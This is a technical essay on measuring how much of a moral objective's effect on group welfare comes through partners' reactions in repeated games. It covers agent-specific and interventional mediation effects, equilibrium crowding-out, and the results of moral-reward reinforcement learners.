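In their medical example, the early HIV drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. No experiment can answer this in general, because pneumonia affects survival directly and also determines who takes antibiotics. The same question about painkillers is answerable, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

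The proof uses two invented models that no experiment can distinguish. In both, an intermediate variable equals 1 in two thirds of cases without the treatment and in one third with it. The treatment changes the variable in every case in the first model, raising it in some and lowering it in others, but in only a third of cases in the second. Avin and colleagues then add an outcome that depends on the variable along two routes. When they block one route, the outcome occurs with probability 1 in the first model and 5/6 in the second. They also prove the converse, that experiments are enough to determine the path-specific effect if no variable is a recanting witness and no hidden factor affects two of the variables in the model.

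For software agents, x is an odd quantity because it depends on how a program turns random numbers into moves. One program might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperate if the number is below 0.2 when it is selfish, or below 0.6 when it is moral. Then x is 0.2. Another program might cooperate on numbers below 0.2 when selfish and above 0.4 when moral. It has the same cooperation rates, but x is 0. The mediated effect would differ by 0.4 points between the two programs, although nobody could tell them apart by playing against them. This difference seems irrelevant to anyone who cares about the agents' values.

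Choosing suitable payoffs can avoid the problem. Avin and colleagues note that a recanting witness causes no problem in linear models. With the payoffs of Tennant and colleagues, group welfare in a round is 4 points plus 1 for each player that cooperates, so x drops out. The experimenter can then credit each player with the change in how often it cooperates. In the ten-round game against tit-for-tat, welfare would rise from 41 to 60, with 10 of the 19 points coming from the treated agent's moves and 9 from the partner's, whichever player's change is counted first. This answers only the accounting version of the question. It doesn't show how many of a reactive agent's moves were replies to its partner.

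### Three worlds

*Agent-Specific Effects* offers a definition that suits repeated games. The agents whose reactions it measures are called effect agents. In the paper's main example, an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis over several rounds, and a clinician can override them. If a different recommendation would have saved the patient, that may be because the treatment was better or because the recommendation would have prompted the clinician to override the AI.

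For example, suppose two tit-for-tat players meet for ten rounds, and the treated agent defects in the first round by mistake. Each player copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting and together earn 5 points a round. They would have earned 6 points a round if the treated agent had cooperated in the first round. The total effect of changing this one move is 10 points, and the effect agent is the partner.

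| | Treated agent's moves | Partner's moves | Group welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World 1:** first move is C | C C C C C C … | C C C C C C … | 60 |
| **World 2:** first move is D | D C D C D C … | C D C D C D … | 50 |
| **World 3:** treated agent from world 2, partner from world 1 | D C D C D C … | C C C C C C … | 55 |
| **Path-specific version** | D C D C D C … | C C C D C D … | 51 |

The first world contains the alternative move and the second contains the reference move. In the third world, the treated agent makes the moves from the second and the partner makes the moves from the first. The partner-specific effect is the welfare of the third world minus that of the second:

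ASE = E[W(world 3)] − E[W(world 2)] = 55 − 50 = 5.

The last row shows why the definition needs a third world. A path-specific effect would change the first move that the partner sees but fix all the treated agent's later moves at their values from the second world. The partner would then copy one cooperation in round 2 and afterwards respond to the old alternation, so only one of its moves would change and the effect would be 1 point. But the partner's cooperation in rounds 4, 6, 8 and 10 is also part of its reaction, because the treated agent would have kept cooperating and the partner would have kept responding. The agent-specific effect includes those later responses because it uses the partner's moves from a game in which both players react freely to each other, paired with the treated agent's old moves.

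The sepsis example shows another fault in the path-specific version. Suppose a clinician ignores the AI's recommendations and takes over whenever the patient is in critical condition. A different first treatment could change the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's later decisions, but the path-specific effect is always zero here because it holds the patient's next condition at its old value. Letting that condition change fixes this case, but the measure can then be positive even for a clinician who never overrides the AI. In the paper's simulations, the path-specific measure attributed part of the effect to such clinicians, whereas the agent-specific effect fell to zero as the clinician's trust in the AI became complete.

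Those simulations also suggest that a large total effect can come mostly from someone else's response. The researchers took treatments that had failed and looked for AI recommendations that would have raised the chance of success by more than 0.8. Even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly well (0.6 on a scale where 1 is complete trust), close to 40% of these recommendations had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. Because the patients and clinicians were simulated, the percentage is weak evidence about real hospitals.

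### The assumption that fixes the missing number

The third world combines moves from two games, so it has the recanting witness problem. *Agent-Specific Effects* proves that even experimental data can't determine the effect in general when the outcome comes more than one step after the action. The paper assumes noise monotonicity to get a single answer.

The assumption is about the hidden random draw behind each move or event. For each variable, the analyst orders the possible values, such as "defect" below "cooperate". The assumption holds if, in any given circumstances, a higher draw never produces a lower value. In the two-round example, a draw that makes the agent cooperate when its cooperation rate is 0.2 must also make it cooperate when the rate is 0.6. The unknown x is then the smaller of the two rates, 0.2, and the mediated effect is 1.2 points, the lowest value in the possible range.

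For a game that has already taken place, the calculation has three steps:

1. Draw values of the hidden randomness that are consistent with the recorded game.
2. Rerun the game with the alternative action and the same random values, and note the effect agents' moves.
3. Rerun it with the original action, forcing the effect agents to make the noted moves and the others to make their recorded ones.

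The effect is the average outcome over many draws minus the recorded outcome. With software agents, an experimenter who has logged the random draws can skip the averaging.

One objection to noise monotonicity is that nobody can check it by watching the agents play. The paper shows that for any agents and any environment of the kind it studies, some noise-monotonic model produces exactly the same observable behaviour. This makes the assumption widely usable, but it also means that no record of play could contradict it. The assumption is false for the program in the earlier example that cooperates on numbers above 0.4, but nobody could tell this from its cooperation rates.

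The choice of ordering can also change the effects when there are three or more moves, as in a public goods game with several contribution levels. With only two moves, reversing the ordering changes nothing. In a test where six agents moved up, down or straight on through a graph, a wrong ordering significantly affected the accuracy of the estimates, although complete reversal did little harm. The conclusions about the clinician's trust held under five other randomly chosen sets of orderings.

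### Effects through agents and through the state

The three-worlds definition isolates the effect through one agent but doesn't account for the whole change in the outcome. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* accounts for the whole change by splitting it into the effect that passes through all later decisions and the effect that passes through the state of the environment, such as the patient's condition.

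In the game of two tit-for-tat players, the agent part replaces all the moves after the first round with those from the better game but keeps the initial defection. Welfare is then 5 + 9 × 6 = 59, so the agent part is 9 points. Restoring the initial cooperation adds the last point, which is the change in the first round's payoff. The theorem behind this split is

total effect = agent part − reverse state part,

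where the reverse state part is what changes if the later decisions stay new but the state evolves as it did after the old action. Here it is 59 − 60 = −1, and 9 − (−1) = 10. The minus sign has the same origin as in Pearl's formula for the total effect. Simply adding the agent part to the ordinary state part (new action, old decisions) doesn't work in general, because those two can interact.

The paper then uses the Shapley value to divide the agent part among the agents. In the small game, the partner's changed moves contribute 5 points and the treated agent's later moves contribute 4, which add up to 9 without any averaging because the two players' changed moves fall in different rounds. In the sepsis simulations, the effects through the clinician and the AI often did not add up, with discrepancies of up to 95%. The Shapley value's shares always add up, and it treats agents alike, gives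 nothing to an agent that adds nothing, and never lowers an agent's share when its contributions rise. A known theorem, which the paper carries over to this setting, shows that no other division has all of these properties.

At step 10 of one simulated patient's treatment, the clinician followed the AI's advice to use mechanical ventilation, and the treatment later failed. Giving vasopressors instead would have led to success with a probability of about 0.82. Of this effect, 0.374 (45.6%) passes through later decisions by the clinician and the AI, and 0.446 through the patient's condition. The paper suggests that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses should bear 73.5% of the blame. By subtraction, the AI's later decisions account for the other 26.5%, and the clinician's own later decisions account for the rest of the 45.6%, about 19%. In game terms, only the 26.5% is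 partner-mediated, so treating the whole 45.6% as the partner's reaction would overstate it considerably.

The division assigns effects to the agents whose moves change the environment, so a partner that only communicates can receive no credit even when its messages affect the outcome. In another experiment, a language model gave instructions to two agents that carried objects across a grid. The researchers forced one carrier to pick up a different object, and the model responded by sending it to a different destination. The carrier still received the whole agent part and the model none, because the model's instructions couldn't change the environment without a carrier. When the researchers instead changed the model's instruction so that the carrier picked up the same alternative object, the total effect was the same, but all of it passed through the carrier's response. Likewise, in a game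 with messages, a partner that persuades the treated agent to cooperate could receive no credit.

### From one changed action to a new objective

Both papers change a single action and keep every agent's policy fixed. Neither tests a new objective, but researchers can adapt their definitions to cover one.

The simplest way is to add the objective to the causal model as a variable that influences each of the treated agent's moves. The general version of the definition in *Agent-Specific Effects*, the fixed path-specific effect, allows any variable to be the cause. The first world is the whole game under the moral objective, and the second is the whole game under the selfish one. In the third, the treated agent makes its selfish moves while the partner makes its moves from the moral game. For ten rounds against tit-for-tat, this gives 50 − 23 = 27 points, the same as the mediated effect when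 the partner changes first. The paper's proof that noise monotonicity is sufficient also covers the general version if the assumption also links what the treated agent would do under the two objectives. That is a strong requirement for a model whose prompt has changed, because the same random draw may not have a comparable meaning under both prompts.

After a single changed action, all of the treated agent's later moves are reactions, and the decomposition can place them in the agent part. Under a new objective, however, each later move reflects both a new rule and a new history. In the game with a reactive moral agent, the combined effect was 28 points, but only 4 remained when the agent faced the partner's old, recorded moves. Putting all 28 in the "treated agent" category hides this difference, so the experimenter should report the live replay as well as the recorded one.

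Both papers also assume that each agent's policy stays the same throughout. A frozen language model fits this assumption if the state includes everything the model reads. A learning partner violates it, and *Agent-Specific Effects* leaves policies that change over time to later work.

Another approach is to split the treatment, as in the one-round game where the treated agent has one objective and the partner hears another. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this idea into a theory of mediation that future randomised trials could test, without referring to two worlds at once. It proves that, under a standard causal model, its effects stay closely tied to the natural ones unless there is a recanting witness, as there is in most repeated games. A false announcement is still a valid experiment over ten rounds, but it measures only the effect of the announcement,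 because the partner also learns from the treated agent's moves.

### Drawing the partner's moves at random

A less ambitious approach draws the partner's moves at random from a collection of games played under the other objective, rather than trying to establish what the partner would have done in the same game under that objective. Statisticians call the results interventional effects, or randomised interventional effects. With software agents, this means replaying a randomly chosen recording of the partner.

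The definitions look like the natural ones, with a random draw G in place of the partner's own moves M. With the partner changing first, the mediated part is

E[W(0, G(1))] − E[W(0, G(0))],

where G(1) comes from a moral game and G(0) from a selfish one. The unknown x disappears, because a randomly chosen recording has no connection to the treated agent's first move. This is the main attraction in repeated games. As Miles (2022) explains in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, researchers can estimate these effects without cross-world independence, even when the treatment affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. The treated agent's early moves are exactly such a common cause.

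The price is that the parts no longer add up to the ordinary total effect. The two-round example shows this:

| Expected welfare over two rounds | Partner's own moves | Partner's moves drawn from other games |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish treated agent | 8.00 | 8.32 |
| Moral treated agent | 10.00 | 10.48 |
| Effect of the objective | 2.00 | 2.16 |

Tit-for-tat matches its second move to the treated agent's first, so in ordinary games the second round always ends in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. A random recording breaks this match and produces more rounds in which only one player cooperates. These rounds are worth 5 points in total, more than the average of mutual cooperation (6) and mutual defection (2), so welfare rises before anyone's objective changes. The interventional effect of 2.16 splits into 1.04 through the partner and 1.12 through the treated agent. The partner's share is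 below the range of 1.2 to 1.6 that was possible for the natural mediated effect.

An experimenter who overlooks this may mix the two kinds of effect. Playing the selfish agent against random recordings from moral games gives 9.36 points. Subtracting the 8.00 points from ordinary selfish games leaves 1.36, but that difference counts the effect of the broken match as part of the partner's reaction. The correct baseline is the 8.32 points obtained by replaying recordings from other selfish games.

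Miles raises the more serious objection that an interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even when no individual case involves mediation. In his counterexample, the treatment changes the mediator only in one group, and the mediator affects the outcome only in the other. Because mediator values are drawn at random across both groups, the second group can receive values that the treatment changed in the first, and these change its outcomes.

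The same mistake is easy to make with recordings of games. Suppose half of the games are ordinary one-round prisoner's dilemmas with a partner that always defects. In the other half, the partner cooperates whenever it is told that the treated agent is moral, but its move doesn't affect welfare. No game contains a mediated effect. But if the experimenter pools the recordings, half of those from games with a moral agent are cooperative, and some of these are replayed in ordinary dilemmas. When the treated agent is selfish, each cooperative recording replayed in an ordinary dilemma raises welfare from 2 points to 5. This produces an apparent mediated effect of 0.75 points, averaged over all games.

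In a 2017 defence of these effects that Miles quotes, VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen expected this to happen only in "extremely unusual settings", since it requires that the two groups don't overlap at all. Miles replies that ruling out such cases requires an extra assumption, and that one natural version of it still doesn't guarantee that the estimate has the right sign. The estimate could be negative even if the mediated effect were zero or positive in every case, so an experimenter might report that partners' reactions reduce welfare when they never do.

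Software experiments can avoid part of this problem, because the experimenter knows which game, model and description each recording came from and can draw only from matching games. In the example above, this would bring the apparent mediation back to zero. Matching on the treated agent's early moves is harder to justify, because its objective influences those moves. Miles considers two ways of matching on a variable that the treatment affects, and neither restores the guarantees.

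*Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) repeats both complaints, about the total and about false mediation, and proposes different interventions to avoid them. In a repeated game, though, an experimenter can produce every quantity in the interventional effect by playing back recordings. The effect describes what would happen if the partner behaved as partners of moral agents typically do, regardless of what the treated agent did in this particular game.

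## What equilibrium models predict about partners' reactions

The calculations so far took the partner's behaviour as given, in the form of a probability, a script or a recording. Equilibrium models derive it from the partner's own objective. They assume that each player makes a best response, the move that best serves its objective given what the other player does. A pair of moves that are best responses to each other is a Nash equilibrium. If partners behave this way, the payoffs determine whether their reactions add to the effect of changing an agent's moral objective or cancel it.

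### The split at equilibrium

Let a be the treated agent's move and b the partner's move, where both are amounts, such as effort, output or a gift. Let t be the weight the treated agent puts on its moral objective. The treated agent's best response is a = A(b, t). The partner's best response is b = B(a), which doesn't depend directly on t because the partner's objective stays the same.

The slope r_A is how much the treated agent's best response changes when the partner raises its move by one unit, and r_B is how much the partner's best response changes when the treated agent raises its move by one unit. A_t is how much the treated agent's move changes per unit of t if the partner doesn't react. W_a and W_b are the gains in group welfare from one more unit of the treated agent's move and of the partner's move, respectively.

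Suppose t rises slightly. Per unit of t, the treated agent changes its move by A_t, the partner replies with a change of r_B A_t, the treated agent replies to that with r_A r_B A_t, and so on. If the product r_A r_B lies between −1 and 1, these adjustments shrink and the treated agent's total change is

A_t (1 + r_A r_B + (r_A r_B)² + …) = A_t / (1 − r_A r_B).

The partner's move changes by r_B times this amount. The change in group welfare per unit of t is therefore

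dW/dt = (W_a + r_B W_b) × A_t / (1 − r_A r_B).

The bracket is the welfare gained when the treated agent raises its move by one unit and the partner replies. The denominator measures feedback, which enlarges the treated agent's own change when both slopes have the same sign and shrinks it when they have opposite signs. Feedback enlarges the change even when both slopes are negative, because the partner gives less when the treated agent gives more, and the treated agent then gives still more to make up for the shortfall.

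Multiplying out gives the same three parts as the game between two tit-for-tat players:

- The direct effect, with the partner's move fixed and the treated agent free to respond to it, is W_a A_t.
- The treated agent's replies to the partner's changed move add W_a A_t × r_A r_B / (1 − r_A r_B).
- The partner's changed move itself adds r_B W_b A_t / (1 − r_A r_B).

For a very small change in t, it doesn't matter which player changes first, because the interaction is the product of two small changes and is therefore negligible. The order matters again when the change is large.

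### Complements and substitutes

The sign of r_B determines whether the partner moves in the same direction as the treated agent or the opposite one. Economists call moves strategic complements if a higher move by one player raises the other's best move, and strategic substitutes if it lowers it. The distinction became standard through the study of competing firms. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) showed that firms underinvest in fixed costs when their moves are complements. They also found, more generally, that whether aggressive behaviour in one market helps or hurts a firm in another depends partly on whether rivals' products in that other market are strategic substitutes or complements.

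*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) uses a game that covers both possibilities. The treated agent chooses a and earns (α − kb − a)a, while the partner chooses b and earns (α − ka − b)b. If k is negative, the game resembles a joint project in which each player's effort makes the other's more productive. If k is positive, it resembles a market in which each firm's output lowers the other's price. For illustration, α = 15 and the moral objective adds t times the partner's payoff to the treated agent's own.

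| Effect on group welfare per unit of t, starting from t = 0 | Joint project (k = −½) | Shared market (k = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's move at the start | 10 | 6 |
| Slope of each player's best response | ¼ | −¼ |
| Direct effect | 12.50 | 4.50 |
| Treated agent's replies to the partner | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Partner's changed move | 3.33 | −1.20 |
| Total effect | 16.67 | 3.60 |

In the joint project, the altruist works harder, and so does its partner. In the shared market, the altruist produces less to help its rival, and the rival responds by producing more, which cancels part of the gain. Group welfare here counts only the two firms. Their customers would lose from the altruist's lower output, so group welfare is a poor measure of the moral value of this change.

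The formula applies to small changes. In the joint project, a weight of 0.1 raises welfare by 1.62 points, close to the predicted 1.67. A weight of 1 makes the treated agent a full utilitarian and raises welfare by 11.2 points, well short of the predicted 16.7.

In *What to maximize if you must* (2007), Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel split the effect of a change in a player's preferences on that player's own payoff into a direct part, through its own move, and an indirect part, through its opponent's. For a small change away from selfishness, the direct part is almost zero, because the player was already making the move that maximized its payoff and a slight departure from that move barely lowers it.

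The same argument applies to the partner. It is still making its best-paying move, so its own small adjustment barely affects its payoff. The partner therefore receives the direct effect on group welfare and the effect of the treated agent's further replies, while the treated agent receives the effect of the partner's changed move. Per unit of t, the treated agent gains 3.33 points in the joint project and loses 1.20 in the shared market.

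This gives an experimenter a rough check that requires no replay. If the treated agent's own payoff rises after a small moral change, the partner's reaction was helpful. The check relies on the treated agent having been a selfish best responder before the change, a strong assumption for a language model. It also becomes less accurate as the change grows. At a weight of 0.1 in the joint project, the treated agent gains 0.27 points rather than the predicted 0.33.

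### When the partner cancels the whole gain

Shared goods can produce a much stronger offset. Suppose two players each have w points, with w at least 20, and each chooses a gift g to a common good. Each earns

w − g + 10 ln G,

where G is the total given and ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra point in the total is worth less than the one before. One more point costs the giver 1 and returns 10/G. A selfish player therefore gives until the total reaches 10 and then stops. Let each give 5 at the start. Other divisions of the 10 points are also equilibria.

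Group welfare is 2w − G + 20 ln G, which is highest when the total given, G, is 20. If the treated agent acquires a duty to give 8 and the partner keeps giving 5, the total rises from 10 to 13, and the direct effect is a welfare gain of 2.25 points. But a selfish partner wants a total of 10, so it cuts its gift to 2. The total returns to 10, and the mediated effect of −2.25 cancels the direct effect. The treated agent ends up 3 points poorer and the partner 3 points richer.

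A Kantian agent does no better. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, define a family of preferences that mix self-interest with the question of what would happen if everyone acted the same way. If π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y, the agent maximises

(1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x),

where κ is its degree of morality. At κ = 1 it chooses the gift that would be best if both players gave it, here 10 points each. The selfish partner then gives nothing, and the total is still 10.

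| Treated agent's objective | Its gift | Partner's gift | Total effect on welfare | Direct effect if the partner still gave 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Duty to give 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Fully Kantian | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.11 |
| Duty to give 12 | 12 | 0 | 1.65 | 3.61 |
| Utilitarian | 20 | 0 | 3.86 | 3.33 or 3.86 |

The duty to give 12 has some effect because the partner can't reduce its gift below zero. The utilitarian produces the full possible gain because it keeps giving until the total reaches 20, but it loses 8.07 points while its partner gains 11.93.

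The utilitarian's direct effect can be calculated in two ways, both with the partner's gift fixed at 5. If the experimenter keeps the utilitarian's gift at its equilibrium level of 20, the total is 25, more than the group needs, and welfare rises by 3.33. If the utilitarian instead chooses again, it gives 15, the total is 20, and welfare rises by 3.86.

With transplanted moves, the sign of the mediated effect depends on which agent changes first. If the treated agent changes first, the partner's withdrawal adds 0.54 points, because it removes an excess from the pool. If the partner changes first, its withdrawal leaves only the selfish agent's 5 points in the pool and subtracts 8.86 points, and the direct effect is then 12.73. When the treated agent can choose again at each step, the mediated effect is zero in both orders, because a selfish agent restores the total to 10 and a utilitarian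 restores it to 20. Letting the agent choose again seems more informative here, because no utilitarian would give 20 if its partner was already giving 5.

### How much of the crowding-out survives

Economists call this kind of offset crowding-out. The best-known result is a neutrality theorem, which *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* credits to Warr, Kemp, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian. In its basic form, moving wealth between people who all give to a public good does not change the total supply of the good, as long as the same people keep giving. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) derive a similar result for government provision, which does not change the total supply until it has driven private gifts to zero.

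A duty to give differs from a transfer of wealth, after which every giver is free to adjust, including those whose wealth changed. The dutiful agent isn't free to adjust, so only the partner can offset the increase. In the example, the partner offsets all of it only because a point kept for private use is always worth 1. Suppose each player has 15 points and earns ln(15 − g) + ln G. Both again give 5 at the start, but private points now become less valuable as a player keeps more of them. When the treated agent gives 8, the partner cuts its gift to 3.5 instead of 2, so total giving rises by half of the treated agent's increase.

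Neutrality also fails if people enjoy giving in itself, which economists call warm glow, or if they value their own gifts to a good more than other people's. For example, if 8 ln G + ln g replaces 10 ln G in the original payoff, part of the benefit comes from the player's own gift. Both players still start at 5. When the treated agent gives 8, its partner gives 3.37, so the total rises by 1.37 instead of the 3 it would rise if the partner kept giving 5.

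Crowding-out also depends on what the players know. Barbieri and Malueg study givers with private information and find that crowding-out can be one-for-one, smaller or larger, so partners could cut their own contribution by more than the treated agent adds. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* identifies another condition, that givers ignore how their gifts affect the relative prices of private goods. This condition matters for countries that fund a shared good, but not for a laboratory game with a fixed payoff table.

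Full crowding-out is therefore a special case, whereas partial crowding-out requires only that a selfish partner values an additional point in the pool less as the pool grows.

### Whether the partner knows

In a one-round game, the partner chooses its best response to the move it expects from the treated agent, and the equilibrium formula assumes this expectation is correct. If the treated agent's new objective is secret, the partner plays as before and only the direct effect remains. Secrecy would lower the gain in the joint project from 16.67 to 12.50 per unit of t, but raise it in the shared market from 3.60 to 4.50. Announcing a moral objective therefore increases the gain where moves are complements and reduces it where they are substitutes, at least in these two games.

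In models of how preferences evolve, players choose moves according to their preferences, but their material payoffs decide which preferences spread. A preference that departs from self-interest directly lowers its holder's material payoff, so it survives only if something else makes up the loss. Opponents who can observe the preference can make up the loss by changing how they play. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz and colleagues prove that, in almost every game of the type they study, a player benefits from some degree of almost any distortion of their goals.

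A favourable distortion benefits the player who has it, though, and it may be spite. In the game with payoffs (α − kb − a)a, earlier work cited in *The dynamic evolution of preferences* found that the evolutionarily stable weight on the other player's payoff is −k/(2 + k). This is a third in the joint project above and minus a fifth in the shared market. For a narrower range of k, Heifetz and colleagues show that selection leads to this weight from any initial mix that includes all the possible weights. In the market, a firm gains by being known to dislike its rival, because the rival cuts back. This gain is partner-mediated, and the pair as a whole loses.

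The proof in *What to maximize if you must* uses calculus on continuous moves, so it doesn't apply directly to a choice between cooperating and defecting. A slight change in preferences may not affect that choice. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma from the earlier examples, for example, an agent facing a defector cooperates only when its weight on the partner's payoff exceeds a quarter.

When preferences are hidden, opponents can't reward them, and selfishness prevails if players meet at random. Alger and Weibull confirm this result, which was found earlier by Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) and by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007). If players tend to meet their own type, evolution favours the Kantian mixture above, with κ equal to the index of assortativity. When one type is rare, this index is the common type's probability of meeting its own type minus the rare type's probability of meeting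 the common type. It is 0 under random matching and ½ between siblings. The compensation here comes from who meets whom, so moral behaviour can survive without any partner reacting to it.

The effect seems to shrink gradually as preferences go from fully visible to fully secret. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* calculates this for overconfidence, where a player overestimates α, the return on its own move. In the shared market with α = 15, evolution leads to an overestimate of 0.79 if opponents always observe it, 0.40 if they observe it half the time, and zero if they never do. In a separate example in *What to maximize if you must*, payoff maximisation still fails to take over the population when players see each other's preferences with some random error.

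An agent's own announcement may not count as observation. Heifetz and colleagues note that opponents will ignore a claimed disposition if anyone can claim it without giving anything up. A statement from the experimenter in the partner's prompt can count if the partner has reason to believe it.

In a repeated game, the partner can learn from moves alone. In the games covered by *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, play converges to the equilibrium if each player makes its best reply to the other's last move, even if neither knows the other's objective. When the best-reply slopes are a quarter, as in the joint project, convergence takes only a few rounds. Hiding the objective in a ten-round experiment would therefore delay the partner's reaction but not prevent it.

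### When an altruist can't threaten

In repeated games, a player may also cooperate because it fears retaliation. Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruism makes people exploitable and can leave everyone worse off, partly because an altruist may take undesirable actions to discourage exploitation. They also argue that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayal.

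The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this can happen. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ. Two selfish players can sustain cooperation if each threatens to defect forever once the other defects. A player that defects earns 5 points instead of 3 in that round, but then 1 instead of 3 in every later round. The threat deters defection if δ is at least ½.

If the treated agent adds t times its partner's payoff to its own, it values cooperating against a defector at 5t and defecting at 1 + t. It therefore prefers to cooperate when t is above 1/4, and its threat of permanent defection is no longer credible. If the treated agent is a utilitarian (t = 1), a selfish partner can defect without being punished, which lowers the pair's total payoff by 1 point a round. The treated agent cooperates both before and after the change, so the direct effect of the change is zero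 and the whole loss is partner-mediated.

Permanent defection isn't the only possible punishment, which weakens this argument. Suppose that after the partner cheats, the utilitarian defects for one round while the partner cooperates, and then both return to cooperation. If the utilitarian fails to punish, the partner defects from then on. Punishing lowers the group's total by 1 point once, whereas failing to punish lowers it by 1 point in every later round. A sufficiently patient utilitarian will therefore punish. The partner gains 2 points by cheating but loses 3 in the next round. This arrangement is an equilibrium if δ is at least ⅔.

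So the model allows both a loss of 1 point a round and no loss at all, and it doesn't determine which of these equilibria the players will reach. *What to maximize if you must* gives this as a reason its results don't extend to infinitely repeated games, because a small change in preferences can have opposite effects depending on the equilibrium.

The prediction changes again if both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. Two selfish players should defect in the last round, since no retaliation can follow. Because they will defect in the last round anyway, neither can deter the other from defecting in the ninth, and so on back to the first. An experimenter who announces the number of rounds therefore removes the threat of retaliation even between selfish players, who earn 20 points together. If one player is instead a utilitarian, that player cooperates throughout while the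 selfish partner defects, and together they earn 50. The moral change now adds 30 points, all of them direct, because the partner defects either way.

### Whether partners best-respond at all

All these predictions assume that partners competently pursue their own payoffs. The games most common in experiments with language models make this assumption easy to test. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, or a one-round public goods game with a fixed return on each point, a selfish player's best move doesn't depend on what the others do. The slope r_B is therefore zero, and so is the predicted partner-mediated effect, even if the partner knows the treated agent's new objective. A partner that reacts in either game is not a selfish best responder.

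People often don't play selfishly. Many are conditional cooperators, who give more when they expect others to give more. Language models' responses to the moral descriptions used by Backmann et al. suggest that they also depart from selfish play in ways that have little to do with payoffs.

A partner that matches gifts can reverse the prediction. In the earlier game with payoff w − g + 10 ln G, the partner might raise its gift by half a point for every point the treated agent adds. If so, when the treated agent takes on its duty to give 8, the partner gives 6.5, whereas a selfish partner would give 2. Group welfare rises by 2.93 points with the matching partner and by zero with the selfish one. The direct effect is 2.25 in both cases.

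The formula for dW/dt can still be useful when partners don't maximise anything, because it only requires a stable reply, B(a), to the treated agent's move. An experimenter can measure that reply by scripting the treated agent's gifts at several levels and recording what the partner gives back. But the experimenter can no longer predict the slope of B(a) from the payoff table, or use the shortcut of reading the partner's contribution from the treated agent's payoff.

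The requirement of a stable reply is hard for a language model to meet. Ye and colleagues found sensitivity to prompt format, so a slope measured with one prompt may not hold with another. The experimenter would need to measure the slope again for each model and prompt, preferably at gift levels close to those the moral objective produces.

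## Agents trained with moral rewards and partners that learn

Equilibrium models assume that a partner finds its best reply. In reinforcement learning, where an agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, the partner has to discover that reply by trial and error, often while the treated agent is still learning too. The partner may need thousands of rounds to find it, or may settle on a different reply.

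Early work mostly tested whether researchers could train a moral agent at all. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, built neural-network agents with trainable virtues and reported that they learned to handle a shared-resource problem. A year later, Tennant and colleagues paired agents that had different moral rewards, which lets us study what happens when one of two selfish learners is given a moral reward.

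### Replacing one selfish learner

Both players in the 2023 study use Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each move, given the pair of moves in the previous round. They start by moving at random and do so less and less often until, at round 10,000, they always choose the move with the higher estimate. Each pair plays 100 separate runs.

| Learner | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff |
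| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between the payoffs ÷ their sum) |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Mixed | Half the equality reward, plus half of a rescaled kindness reward |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish learner exploits utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed partners, because all four always cooperate with it. Replacing one member of a selfish pair with an equality learner does not change the outcome, because the equality learner also defects against a selfish partner.

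The published results are enough to split the effect of giving one agent a utilitarian objective into a direct part and a part that comes through its partner. With this study's payoffs, the order of the changes doesn't matter. The appendix of *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas* (2023) adds scripted partners to the comparison.

| Partner | Welfare with a selfish agent | Welfare with a utilitarian agent | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
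|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script: always cooperates | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Script: always defects | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Script: tit-for-tat | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Selfish learner | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Utilitarian learner | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Equality learner | 4 | about 5.8 | 1 | about 0.8 |

These figures are from the final round, after exploration has ended. Of the three learning partners in the table, only the equality learner plays differently when the agent's objective changes. It earns the full reward of 1 whenever it matches its partner's move, because their payoffs are then equal, but only 0.4 when it cooperates with a defector. It therefore defects against a selfish agent and mostly cooperates with a utilitarian one. It still exploited cooperative partners in 15–20% of runs, but according to the appendix, this disappeared when training lasted 50,000 rounds. If its play against the selfish agent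 stayed the same with this longer training, the mediated effect would rise to 1 point.

The direct effect can also depend on how the partner came to behave as it does. The deontological learner cooperated in every run beside a selfish learner that ended up always defecting, but defected in half of its runs beside a script that always defects. The direct effect is 1 point in the first case and 0.5 in the second, although the partner's final moves are the same. After the partner defects, the reward penalises neither move, so the agent is indifferent between them. Its behaviour toward a persistent defector therefore depends on chance during learning, and training it beside a script instead of a learner may produce a different agent.

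Learning partners also miss replies that would earn them more points. The selfish learner defected even against tit-for-tat. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per round, so always cooperating with tit-for-tat is worth 30 points and always defecting is worth 22. The learner probably needed more rounds, or a faster learning rate, to learn this. Retaliation therefore doesn't automatically teach a selfish learner to cooperate, at least within 10,000 rounds.

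### When the partner should react

The 2023 study also used two games in which a selfish player's best move depends on what the other player does, unlike in the one-round prisoner's dilemma.

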